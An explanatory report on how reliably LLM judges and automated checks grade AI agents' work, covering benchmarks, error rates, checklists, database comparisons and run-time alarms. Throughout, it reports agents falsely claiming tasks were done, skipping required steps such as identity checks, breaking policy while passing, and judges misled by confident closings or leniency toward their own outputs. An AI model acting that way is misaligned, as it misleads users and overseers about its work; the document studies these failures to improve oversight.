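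The team chose the judge model separately for each evaluator, rewrote most of the instructions, and ran many evaluators up to five times, flagging a reply only if it failed every run. The runs stop once the reply passes one, so a typical reply needs little more than one call.

| On 2,482 artificial test cases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that people or fixed rules confirmed as real | 24 | 43 |
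| Precision (share of flags that were real) | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The panels account for only part of this. If a judge wrongly flagged good replies at random 5% of the time, three runs would all flag the same good reply only about 0.01% of the time. But when the team increased the number of runs from one to three for three critical evaluators and changed nothing else, flags fell by only about 40%. Most flags recurred in every run, as expected when repeated runs share their errors. Five evaluators still use a single run, and the one that checks reading level went from flagging 11.3% of cases to none.

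Rohlfs and colleagues mainly credit the new instructions, though they did not test the three changes separately. One common edit, made to 11 of the 21 evaluators, loosened checklists in which any single item could fail the reply. For instance, the old flattery rule could fail a reply for three phrases of praise, even if the reply also corrected the student's work. The new rule fails a reply only if the praise is unmistakable and dominates the reply. Asgari and colleagues had the same problem with single items, since one wrong "no" could fail a good report.

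Raising fewer flags risks missing more failures. If three runs must all fail a reply before it is flagged, and each run independently catches 90% of failures, the panel catches only 73%. To check for missed failures, the team wrote 570 replies with severe, obvious faults, and the final evaluators caught all of them. The team did not test moderate faults. It also tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases it used to report the results, so new cases may produce more false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the replies in those cases and is the judge for 12 of the evaluators, so any leniency towards its own text would have gone unnoticed.

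The method failed for five other evaluators, which had to check whether a reply followed every instruction in a long conversation. At best, they still flagged 2–21% of cases. MagicSchool now plans to pick the most important instructions and write a separate evaluator for each.

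## How well language models judge what an agent did

MagicSchool's least reliable evaluators had to follow many instructions through a long conversation, and judging an agent is a similar job. An agent is a language model that carries out a task through tools, such as a web browser, a phone or a company's database. The judge reads some or all of the trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, often with screenshots.

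An agent's trajectory is harder to judge than a summary or a chat reply, partly because it is long. According to *SeekJudge* (2026), the trajectories of agents that operate computers have grown from tens of steps to hundreds. The outcome, such as a saved file or a placed order, is also outside the text. A screen can look the same whether or not the file was saved.

The agent also describes its own work, and its description can be wrong. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked through flight-booking pages without checking what they showed. The agent told the user that the booking was complete and added both flights to a real calendar as confirmed.

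Finally, an agent can reach the right result by a forbidden route. Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel an order. A judge could be asked three things:

- Did the task succeed? Yes, if the order is cancelled.
- Were there side effects? Yes, if the agent also cancelled a second order.
- Was each step allowed? No, if the agent skipped a required identity check.

An agent's run can pass on one criterion and fail on others. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined runs that τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, had counted as successes. Depending on the agent and the type of task, 27–78% of these runs broke at least one rule, for example by misstating company policy or ignoring the customer's wishes. These figures come from an LLM judge, GPT-5, which was also one of the three agents.

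### Web agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 trajectories from five web-agent benchmarks, with tasks such as shopping, posting on forums and managing IT requests. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL. Six experts recorded whether each run succeeded, whether unnecessary actions could have caused side effects, and whether the agent repeated itself without making progress. On a subset of runs that two experts labelled, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

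The study tested 12 LLM judges and the benchmarks' own rule-based checks. Precision is the share of accepted runs that actually succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that the grader accepted.

| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with the final page as text | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, with the final page as text | 64.3% | 89.8% |
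| NNetNav, an earlier judging method | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed. A developer who trained an agent on the accepted runs would include many failures in the training data.

The rules made the opposite error and missed 44% of the successes. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, and the rule rejected the answer because it accepted only the park's name.

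Grading too harshly or too generously can change which agent looks better. On the WebArena benchmark, the experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded in 42.3% of its runs and the Qwen2.5-VL agent in 33.3%. The rules underestimated both rates, at 25.6% and 29.5%, and the GPT-4o judge overestimated them, at 50.0% and 52.6%. Both methods therefore ranked the Qwen2.5-VL agent higher, although the experts had found it less successful.

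Many of the judge's mistakes came from taking the agent's account as true. One agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then falsely wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In another run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

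Judges did far worse on side effects. GPT-4o mini's precision was only 6.5–7.2%, depending on what it saw of the final page. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer judges on 292 of these runs, 19 of which (6.5%) had side effects. If the share was similar in the full test set, GPT-4o mini's precision was about the same as that of flagging runs at random. The newer LLM judges scored 27–34% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while flagging every run would score about 12%. They were much better at spotting repetition, with an F1 of 84–90%.

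When judging whether an agent had succeeded, the newer judges had a precision of 77–89% and a recall of 35–65%. They accepted fewer failed runs than the 2025 judges but rejected far more successful ones. Missing evidence may explain some of those rejections, because the judges received no screenshots and only a shortened text version of the final page.

### Phone agents

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested judges on 931 agent runs in 59 Android apps. The tasks came from six benchmarks, and people judged 52.8% of the runs successful. The researchers combined six judging methods with five models to make 30 judges, whose accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%.

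An average human annotator would match the final labels about 94% of the time. Pairs of annotators agreed with each other on only 88.4% of runs, so comparing the best judges with that figure may make them seem as good as people.

The most accurate judge used the simplest method. It read the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots from across the run, then gave one verdict. A method that split the task into required sub-goals and checked each one was less accurate with all five models, although with one model the difference could be due to chance. This method accepted a run only if every sub-goal passed, and with GPT-5-mini it rejected 36% of successful runs.

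The best and worst judges were 15 to 23 points apart on each benchmark. To test whether developers can choose a judge using other data, Wang and colleagues picked the most accurate judge on five benchmarks and tried it on the sixth.

| Benchmark left out | Accuracy of the chosen judge | Its rank among 30 | Accuracy of the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-Bench | 90.0% | 3 | 90.5% |
| AndroidWorld | 90.6% | 9 | 95.1% |
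| A3 | 85.7% | 4 | 88.3% |
| AndroidArena | 92.1% | 1 | 92.1% |
| B-MoCA | 90.2% | 5 | 91.9% |
| AndroidLab | 94.9% | 6 | 98.7% |

The chosen judge was on average only 2.2 points less accurate than the best one. This is more encouraging than the large variation between text tasks that Bavaresco and colleagues found, but all six benchmarks use Android and the same four agents. WebJudge-7B, a judge trained on web trajectories, scored 76.3% on the phone runs, slightly lower than any of the 30 judges. The move from web to phone may not fully explain this score, because WebJudge-7B is also a small model.

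Wang and colleagues also studied the runs that at least four of the five existing methods got wrong, leaving out their own simple method.

| Cause of the error | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL 72B |
|---|---|---|
| *Successful runs rejected* | 30 | 7 |
| Relied too much on the last screen | 12 | 1 |
| Did not recognise a valid end state | 9 | 4 |
| The change was not visible on screen | 7 | 1 |
| No screen confirmed the final action | 2 | 1 |
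| *Failed runs accepted* | 18 | 71 |
| The screen looked right | 8 | 17 |
| Only part of the task was done | 5 | 27 |
| The agent ignored a condition | 5 | 27 |

In one successful run, the agent created a folder and then moved to another screen, and the judges rejected the run because the folder was missing from the last screenshot. In a failed run, the task was to find the nearest parking lot, and the judges accepted the agent's answer without checking that the lot was the nearest.

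Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5-mini is a strict judge and Qwen2.5-VL a lenient one. But strictness also depends on the method. With the simple method, GPT-5-mini rejected only 5% of successful runs and accepted 14% of failed ones. Two of the five existing methods show the judge only the last screenshot, so the judge can hardly avoid relying too much on it.

### When the agent says it has finished

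A false success is a run in which the agent says the task is done when it is not. Advani (2026) counted them in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, using 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by agents from eight model families. Advani used the benchmark's result to tell whether each run had failed, and fixed word patterns in the agent's last message to tell whether it had claimed success. In a hand check of 200 failed runs, the patterns matched human labels 91.5% of the time.

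| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes as a share of failures | As a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, which may discourage false claims. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because telecom is the only domain of its kind in the study. In AppWorld, where coding agents use apps for shopping, music and payments, false successes made up 75.8% of failures. That figure covers only two agent designs and excludes 3,120 runs in which the agent reported no result.

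Advani then tested whether five LLM judges could tell false successes from real ones on τ²-bench. Advani scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and with a plain prompt the judges scored between 0.48 and 0.58. The best result with any prompt was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 after Advani removed the agent's closing message. Removing it helped four of the five judges, which is good evidence that confident closings mislead them. Giving the judges five completion criteria to check did not improve on the best plain-prompt result, and giving them the full task specification produced at most 0.63.

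Advani also found that judges rated runs as much more complete when the agent closed confidently than when it admitted failure. This is weaker evidence, because a judge should believe an agent that admits it failed. Some of the low scores may also be due to the benchmark, since Cao and colleagues found that τ-bench had contradictory scoring and left out some legitimate ways to complete a task.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much judges rely on the agent's text. It tested 27 judges on 1,019 human-labelled trajectories from the web, Android, Windows and Ubuntu. The judges normally saw the last five screenshots, plus the agent's thoughts and actions at every step. Removing the thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average. Removing only the thoughts lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

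In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, an LLM judge generally noticed from the tool calls when an agent had claimed success without completing the task. The judge had specific criteria for the task. When an agent had to email a handbook to a new employee, for example, the judge marked one criterion as unmet.

### A classifier that counts words

Advani also trained a small classifier to detect false successes. It counts words and word pairs in the trajectory, gives more weight to rare ones, and combines the weighted counts using decision trees. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on τ²-bench tasks that were not in its training data, and it takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for an LLM judge. Its AUROC on AppWorld was 0.95, but there it only had to separate false successes from failures that the agent had reported.

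| When flagging 10% of runs | False successes found | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 72% | 50% |
| Best LLM judge | 13% | 58% |

The two rows come from different mixes of runs. The share of false successes in a mix must equal the share of runs flagged, times the share of flags that were right, divided by the share of false successes found:

Classifier: 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72 ≈ 7%

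Judge: 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13 ≈ 45%

When 45% of runs are false successes, a judge that flags 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the false successes, even if every flag is right. On the classifier's mix of runs, the LLM judge would find roughly 15% of them, and only about one in ten of its flags would be right. The classifier therefore still leads by a wide margin, and the LLM judge's apparent advantage in the last column disappears.

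However, the classifier was trained on labelled runs from the same domains it was tested on, while the LLM judges were given no labelled runs. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to 0.67, close to the best judge's 0.64. Advani recommends using it to choose which runs people should review, because half of its flags are wrong even in a domain it was trained on.

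### Faults that leave the reply unchanged

Human labels for trajectories are slow to produce and sometimes wrong. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) avoids them by inserting known faults into correct runs from a simulated support desk. The desk's fixed procedure requires the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy and check eligibility before it refunds the exact amount or passes the case on. A script produced 100 correct runs, and a program made 300 faulty ones, each with a single change. Four of the six fault types left the final reply unchanged. For example, an agent that skips the eligibility check before a refund still sends the customer the same message.

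The simplest score for a judge, the share of faulty runs it flags, can overstate how many faults it detects. Qwen2.5 14B, shown only the customer's request and the final reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of runs for each of the four fault types that leave the reply unchanged. It could not have detected these faults, because it received exactly the same text as for the correct run. It also flagged 13 of the 17 correct runs that ended in a full-price refund, so a fault inserted into those runs without changing the reply would appear to have been caught 76% of the time.

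Mohammadi therefore uses paired discrimination:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of the matching correct runs flagged.

Here Δ was 0 for all four types. When the same model saw every step and had to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs, so Δ was 1.00. The instruction mattered as well as the evidence, since Δ was 0.69 in a later test where the model saw every step but had to judge only the reply.

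The judge checked the agent's steps but often failed to check the reply against them. One type of fault added an invented sentence to the reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order". The judge usually found the steps correct and passed the run. It caught one of the four invented sentences, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs.

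Judges may also catch inserted faults more easily than natural ones. Mohammadi ran Qwen2.5 14B as the agent 60 times, and fixed rules found faults in 13 runs, all of them cases where the agent stopped too early. The sample is small, but the step-by-step judge caught only 6 of the 13, a much lower rate than its 44 of 50 for inserted early stops.

### Which evidence helps the judge

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, applied the same method to agents that look up and order tests and drugs in simulated medical records. Six open-weight judges graded 193 correct runs and 416 faulty ones, which had faults such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. The table shows averages for the six judges, and each row adds to the evidence in the row above.

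| What the judge saw | Δ, final answer unchanged | Δ, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Plus the tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Plus the records system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Seeing the system's responses helped most, because a judge can't tell whether a dose suits a patient without the patient's results. Seeing the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered Δ by 0.18 for faults in which the agent misreported a value. Different instructions, including a safety checklist, changed Δ by at most 0.10 when the evidence stayed the same.

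Misreported values remained the hardest faults to catch, even when the judges had all the evidence. In 9 of 40 verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge noted that the value contradicted the record but still called the run safe. MedGemma 27B, a model tuned for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none.

The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check. But among the 587 unaltered runs it accepted, a stricter set of rules found a fault in only 9 (1.5%). In all 9, the agent was right to place no order but had not looked up the result that justified the decision. Cao and colleagues' figures of 27–78% are higher partly because they also counted problems such as ignored preferences.

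### False accepts and false rejects compared

The table compares the two kinds of error across these studies. In the support-desk and medical studies, accepting a run means finding no fault in it.

| Setting and judge | Bad runs accepted | Good runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Phones: Gemini 3 Flash, simple method | 15% | 4% |
| Phones: GPT-5-mini, sub-goal method | 6% | 36% |
| Computer use: Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 9% |
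| Computer use: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13% | 19% |
| Computer use: GPT-4o | 31% | 3% |
| Support desk: Qwen2.5 14B, reply only | 39% | 33% |
| Support desk: Qwen2.5 14B, checking every step | 14% | 0% |
| Medical records: average of six judges, full trajectory | 16% | 6% |

False accepts are the more common problem, although some judges are too strict. False accepts outnumbered false rejects three to one across Sun and colleagues' 27 judges, and about two to one among the strongest judges. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an unfinished task.

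Which kind of error does more harm depends on how the judge is used. In training, a false accept rewards the agent for failing. Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent with each of two equally accurate judges. The agent trained with the judge that made fewer false accepts reached a higher peak, but the two agents tied at the end of training. When judges were used to rank agents, precision alone did not predict how well their rankings matched human ones, but measures that count both false accepts and false rejects did.

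Stronger judges made fewer errors. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate of the 27, at 89.7%, but it still accepted 30% of the failures among 284 especially hard runs, most of which had divided the human annotators. Judging the full set once with Opus cost about $100, and the best judge costing under $3 was right on only 57% of the hard runs. More reasoning improved weak judges by a few points and hardly helped the best ones. A majority vote of three top judges added about one point. At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of runs, but this figure is not very informative, because a judge that accepts every run and one that rejects every run would together reach 100%.

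More screenshots helped only in some settings. The phone judges, which saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning, gained about 2 to 7 points when given 48 screenshots instead of one. Sun and colleagues found no clear trend between one and 16 screenshots, but theirs came only from the end of the run, and their judges also had the agent's thoughts and actions for every step. In the medical study, adding the system's responses reduced both kinds of error, with false rejects falling from 39% to 7%.

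## What a checklist for an agent should ask, and on what evidence

LLM judges often accept failed runs because they rely on the agent's account or lack the evidence that would contradict it. Developers can reduce these errors by giving the judge more specific questions and the evidence needed to answer them. Or they can replace the judge with a program that checks the result directly, for example by looking in the database to see whether a refund went through.

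### A judge that opens the files

A judge can open the files a coding agent leaves behind instead of relying on the agent's description of them. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 55 small AI-development tasks with 365 pass-or-fail requirements. One task is to write a script that hides text in images. Its requirements cover the script, the size and location of the images, and a set of test images that hide the word "FUTURE". Three people judged the work of three coding agents on every requirement, then debated their differences until they agreed, which took 86.5 hours in all.

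The judge checks one requirement at a time. It maps the project's files, finds and reads the relevant ones, and decides whether the agent met the requirement. It can also search the record of the agent's run. The table compares this judge with an ordinary LLM judge on the work of one agent, OpenHands. The last two columns follow from the published agreement rates and totals.

| Judge | Has the record of the run | Agreement with people | Unmet requirements accepted | Met requirements rejected |
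|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 60% | 7% | 83% |
| File-reading | No | 90% | 8% | 11% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 71% | 26% | 34% |
| File-reading | Yes | 90% | 9% | 11% |

Without the record, the ordinary judge did little better than a judge that answered no to everything, which would have agreed with people 57% of the time. Reading the files removed most of its false rejects but none of its false accepts. On work by another agent, GPT-Pilot, false accepts rose from about 2% to 22%. A file can exist and look right without doing what the task required, which may explain some of these errors.

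On OpenHands, the judge's agreement with the human judges rose from 65% to 90% as Zhuge and colleagues let it map, read and locate files. But giving it a memory of its earlier verdicts made it less accurate, because one wrong verdict could lead to others. The full evaluation took two hours and cost about $31, compared with an estimated $1,300 for the human judges.

### Key points and screenshots

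A web agent usually leaves no files, so the judge has to work from screenshots. WebJudge, which Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, designed for this, has three steps:

1. A model reads the task and lists its key points. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and the minimum rating.
2. The model scores each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance to the task and keeps those above a threshold.
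3. The model reads the task, the key points, the chosen screenshots and the agent's actions, then gives one verdict.

WebJudge ignores the agent's final reply, because Xue and colleagues found that replies often contained false claims. It uses the key points to guide its verdict, but doesn't combine them with a formula.

On 300 tasks on live websites, WebJudge with OpenAI's o4-mini matched human verdicts on 85.7% of runs. A method that used the screenshots and the final reply, but not the agent's actions, matched 78.7%. On AgentRewardBench, WebJudge with o4-mini had a precision of 82.0%, close to the 83.8% of the benchmarks' own rules, but it rejected many successful runs. Precision depended heavily on the model, and was 73.7% with GPT-4o.

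An agreement rate doesn't show what share of failed runs a judge accepts. In *StructAgent* (2026), a judge modelled on WebJudge agreed with people on 129 of 150 runs, with 7 false accepts and 14 false rejects. The paper gives the false accepts as 4.7%, which is their share of all 150 runs. If only 50 of the runs had failed, the judge would have accepted 14% of the failed runs.

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared WebJudge with their own checklist judge, the Universal Verifier, and measured the two error rates separately. Each cell below gives the share of failed runs the judge accepted, then the share of successful runs it rejected.

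| Judge | 140 runs used in development | 106 runs with outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% / 33% | 40% / 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% / 57% | 26% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% / 32% | 8% / 31% |

The Universal Verifier writes its checklist from the task alone and selects the most relevant screenshots for each item. It scores the checklist once from the agent's actions and again with the screenshots, which helps expose claims that the screenshots don't support. When both used the same model, it marked far fewer failed attempts as successes than WebJudge did.

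The second column is the fairer test, because Rosset and colleagues refined their judge on the first set. In the second set, though, the outside annotators saw the Universal Verifier's unscored checklist before they labelled the runs, which may have biased their labels towards its verdicts. The published rates imply that only about 17 of the 106 runs succeeded, so the false-reject rates are imprecise.

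### Questions that cause errors

A badly written checklist can make even a careful judge wrong. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better checklists produced about half of their judge's improvement during development. They describe several faults in checklists written by a model:

- Some lines require things that the task never asked for.
- Some lines depend on each other, so the agent loses points several times for one mistake.
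- If the model writes the list while scoring the run, it tends to choose lines that fit what the agent did.
- Some lines apply only in certain conditions. If a user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has none, the judge should score only the line that applies.

Researchers disagree about how to score a checklist item that depends on another. Zhuge and colleagues count a requirement as failed if one it depends on has failed. OpenHands met 43% of the requirements when they counted each one separately, but only 29% under this rule. The stricter count better reflects whether the user can use the result, while the separate count gives a developer more information about which parts went wrong.

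A judge's instructions should also state whether it is grading the agent's conduct or the result. If a login page stops an agent from putting a product in the cart, and the user gave the agent no password, the Universal Verifier can give full marks for conduct and still record that the task failed. It judges the result by whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. By that standard, Rosset and colleagues rejected 8 of 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labelled successful.

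The Universal Verifier also checks separately for side effects that its checklist doesn't cover, such as an agent buying a warranty the user didn't request.

### Learning the questions from labelled runs

A developer who has runs with known outcomes can use them to improve the questions. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, automate this with a method called RubricForge:

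1. A judge grades some labelled runs using general instructions.
2. A model reads the runs that the judge got wrong, along with the correct labels, and rewrites the instructions. It has to describe signs of success or failure that are visible in the run.
3. The system tests the new versions on other labelled runs and keeps the best one.
4. The judge uses that version, unchanged, on new runs.

The method produced five criteria for customer-service tasks. The agent should authenticate the customer, verify the order, fulfil the request with the customer's explicit confirmation, use its tools without errors, and communicate clearly.

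On 62 test runs, 52 of which had failed, the judge accepted 9 of the failures with the general instructions and 6 with the learned criteria. That is a third fewer, although Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half as many, and a difference of three runs could easily be chance (p = 0.248). With either set of instructions, the judge accepted only 2 of the 10 successful runs, so six of the eight runs it accepted with the learned criteria had failed. The judge was a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, and a stronger one might make better use of the criteria.

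The criteria also gave a misleading explanation in one case. A booking tool returned an error because the payment amount was wrong, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. The judge correctly rejected the run but cited authentication as the main criterion. A developer who relied on that explanation would have investigated authentication instead of the failed booking.

### Comparing the database with a target

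If a program grades an agent only by comparing records, a confident closing message can't affect the grade. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) builds customer-service tasks around this idea. Each task has a database, tools for reading and changing it, a company policy, and a language model that plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts.

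The program gives the run a score of

r = r_action × r_output.

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the target, and 0 otherwise. In this task, the only correct change is to record the bottle's return. The second factor is 1 if the agent's replies contain the required information, here the numbers 54.04 and 41.64. The agent passes only if both factors are 1.

This check is fast and gives the same answer every time. It also catches any unwanted change that remains in the database, including changes that nobody thought to put on a checklist. But it works only if the task has exactly one correct final state. Yao and colleagues repeatedly revised their instructions to meet this requirement, and ran each retail task more than 40 times to look for ambiguities. Many tasks on live websites have several acceptable results, and the developer usually can't inspect the site's database.

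Even with an exact target, the program can accept a bad run. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could issue a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the policy but produces the right database. Cao and colleagues describe a customer who falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the account, which showed regular membership, but told a human colleague that the customer was a Gold member. The run passed because the task required only that the agent look up the account and leave the database unchanged.

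The program can also penalise a good run. In another of Cao and colleagues' examples, a customer with a family emergency asked the agent to cancel a flight, which the policy did not allow. The agent refused and offered a new flight for $186, which the customer accepted. The policy allowed this booking, but the target database didn't include it, so the run would have failed if the agent had completed it. It passed only because the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could book.

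Programs can check both the final result and some of the agent's steps. In *ToolSandbox* (2024), annotators define milestones that the agent should reach and "minefields", events that must not occur. But many evaluations check only the end state. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that researchers normally report τ-bench results this way, and *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) grades 1,000 tasks in ten domains by exact database match.

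### Right result, wrong procedure

Cao and colleagues call a run a "corrupt success" if it passes τ-bench's check but breaks a rule on the way. To exclude such runs, they multiply τ-bench's score by the answers to six yes/no questions, with yes as 1 and no as 0:

- Did the agent's actions follow the policy?
- Did it describe the policy correctly?
- Did it do what it claimed to have done?
- Did it report the data correctly?
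- Did it respect the customer's wishes?
- Did it answer the customer's questions?

One no is enough to make the run fail. The table shows how this changes the success rates.

| Agent | Retail, original | Retail, with all six | Airline, original | Airline, with all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

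On retail tasks, Mistral scored higher than Kimi under the original rule, but Kimi scored higher once procedure counted. The stricter rule also made the agents look less dependable. GPT-5 passed all four attempts on 58% of retail tasks under the original rule, but on only 24% with the six questions.

GPT-5 answered the questions as the judge, with access to the policy, the task's correct answer and the full transcript. Cao and colleagues checked its reports of errors in three ways. A program confirmed 215 of 238 reports of unnecessary or forbidden actions by comparing the agent's actions with the expected ones. People checked a random sample of 150 reports of other kinds of error and confirmed 134. The researchers also read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and confirmed 124.

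These checks show that most of the reported errors were real. They don't show how many errors the judge missed, because nobody checked a sample of the runs it had cleared, so the true success rates with correct procedure could be even lower. GPT-5, which also judged its own runs, had the smallest drop in success rate under the stricter rule. It may have followed procedure better, but the checks don't rule out that it judged its own runs leniently.

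The errors also vary in seriousness. Mistral gave one customer a total of $282 when the tool results implied $542. Kimi failed another run for stating a cancellation rule without referring to the policy. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats every violation as equally disqualifying and suggest weighting violations by risk.

### An alarm during the run

A check after the run may come too late to stop a wrong refund. A judge can score the agent's progress after every step, but the developer then needs a rule for when to stop the agent. With a simple cut-off on the score, a long, successful run has many chances to set off a false alarm. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule that limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run.

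After t steps, the judge has given scores S₁ to Sₜ. E-valuator uses them to calculate

Mₜ = p₀(S₁, …, Sₜ) / p₁(S₁, …, Sₜ),

where p₀ is the probability density of those scores in failed runs and p₁ is the density in successful runs. If Mₜ is 4, the scores are four times as typical of failure as of success. The system raises an alarm the first time Mₜ exceeds a threshold, c.

Developers don't know the two densities, so E-valuator trains simple classifiers on labelled runs to estimate the chance of failure from the scores so far. Suppose half of the labelled runs failed, and a classifier puts the chance of failure at 80%. Then Mₜ = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If only 20% of the runs had failed, the same estimate would be much stronger evidence:

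Mₜ = (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.8 / 0.2) = 16.

To set the threshold, E-valuator takes a separate set of successful runs and records the highest value of Mₜ in each. Suppose a developer has 50 such runs and wants 95% confidence that no more than 10% of successful runs set off an alarm. The threshold is then the second-highest of the 50 values. With fewer than 29 successful runs, no threshold can give that guarantee, and E-valuator never raises an alarm.

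In a test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, Sadhuka and colleagues set the false-alarm limit at 40%. E-valuator caught 78% of the failed runs and stopped 31% of the successful ones. A simple cut-off on the judge's scores caught 84% of the failures but stopped 60% of the successes. Most developers would want a limit much lower than 40%, which would generally catch fewer failures.

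The guarantee limits false rejects, but false accepts are more common with agent judges. Developers can reverse the method to limit false accepts, but they then lose the limit on false rejects. Either guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the labelled ones. The tests covered mathematics and question answering, so it isn't clear how well the method works for agents that change databases or use websites.

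### Eight questions about a refund

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds and requires it to verify each customer's identity first. In one run, the agent handles the refund correctly in every other way but skips the identity check. The shop judges the run on eight lines:

| Line | What can check it | Essential? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the agent refund the right order? | Program, using the database | Yes | Yes |
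| 2. Did it refund the right amount? | Program, using the database | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Did the money go to the original payment method? | Program, using the database | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Did the agent leave all other records unchanged? | Program, using the database | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Did the customer confirm the refund before the agent issued it? | LLM judge, using the conversation | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Does the reply describe the refund correctly? | Program for the amount, LLM judge for the rest | Yes | Yes |
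| 7. Is the reply clear and polite? | LLM judge, using the reply | No | Yes |
| 8. Did the agent verify the customer before the refund? | Program, if the agent uses a verification tool that keeps a log | Yes | No |

The average is 7/8, or 0.88. With a pass mark of 0.8, the shop would accept a run that may have sent money to a thief. A pass mark of 0.9 would reject that run, but also one whose only fault was a curt reply.

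Giving line 8 more weight works only while the list stays short. If the other seven lines each have a weight of 1, line 8 needs a weight above 1.75 to bring the average below 0.8. With 20 other lines, it needs a weight above 5. The shop would have to adjust the weight whenever it added a line.

A better rule is to accept the run only if every essential line passes, and to use the average only for the lines that measure quality. The shop should mark a line as essential only if it would reject a run for failing that line, however good the rest was, because a single mistaken "no" on an essential line means the shop rejects a good run.

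How to answer line 8 reliably depends on how the agent verifies customers. If it has to use a verification tool, a program can read the log and check whether verification succeeded before the refund. If it asks customers questions in the chat, an LLM judge may have to decide whether their answers were good enough.

Suppose that judge has a false-accept rate of 10.4%, the figure from Zhu's test on short science answers. The rate for identity checks could be very different. At 10.4%, one judge would miss about 104 of every 1,000 unverified refunds.

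The shop could add a second judge with the same error rate and accept a refund only if both judges accept it. If their errors are independent, they miss

0.104 × 0.104 ≈ 1.1%,

or about 11 out of 1,000. If they always make the same errors, they still miss 10.4%, and the second judge adds nothing. With a correlation of 0.7 between their errors, they miss 7.6%. LLM judges often share errors on text tasks, so the shop shouldn't rely on the 1.1% figure without testing both judges on the same labelled runs. A second judge can also reject more good runs.

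The shop can avoid much of this uncertainty by blocking the refund tool until the verification tool has confirmed the customer's identity. Some of τ-bench's tools enforce rules this way, for example by returning an error if the agent tries to use a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The shop would still need to test the verification tool, since a thief with stolen details might pass the check.
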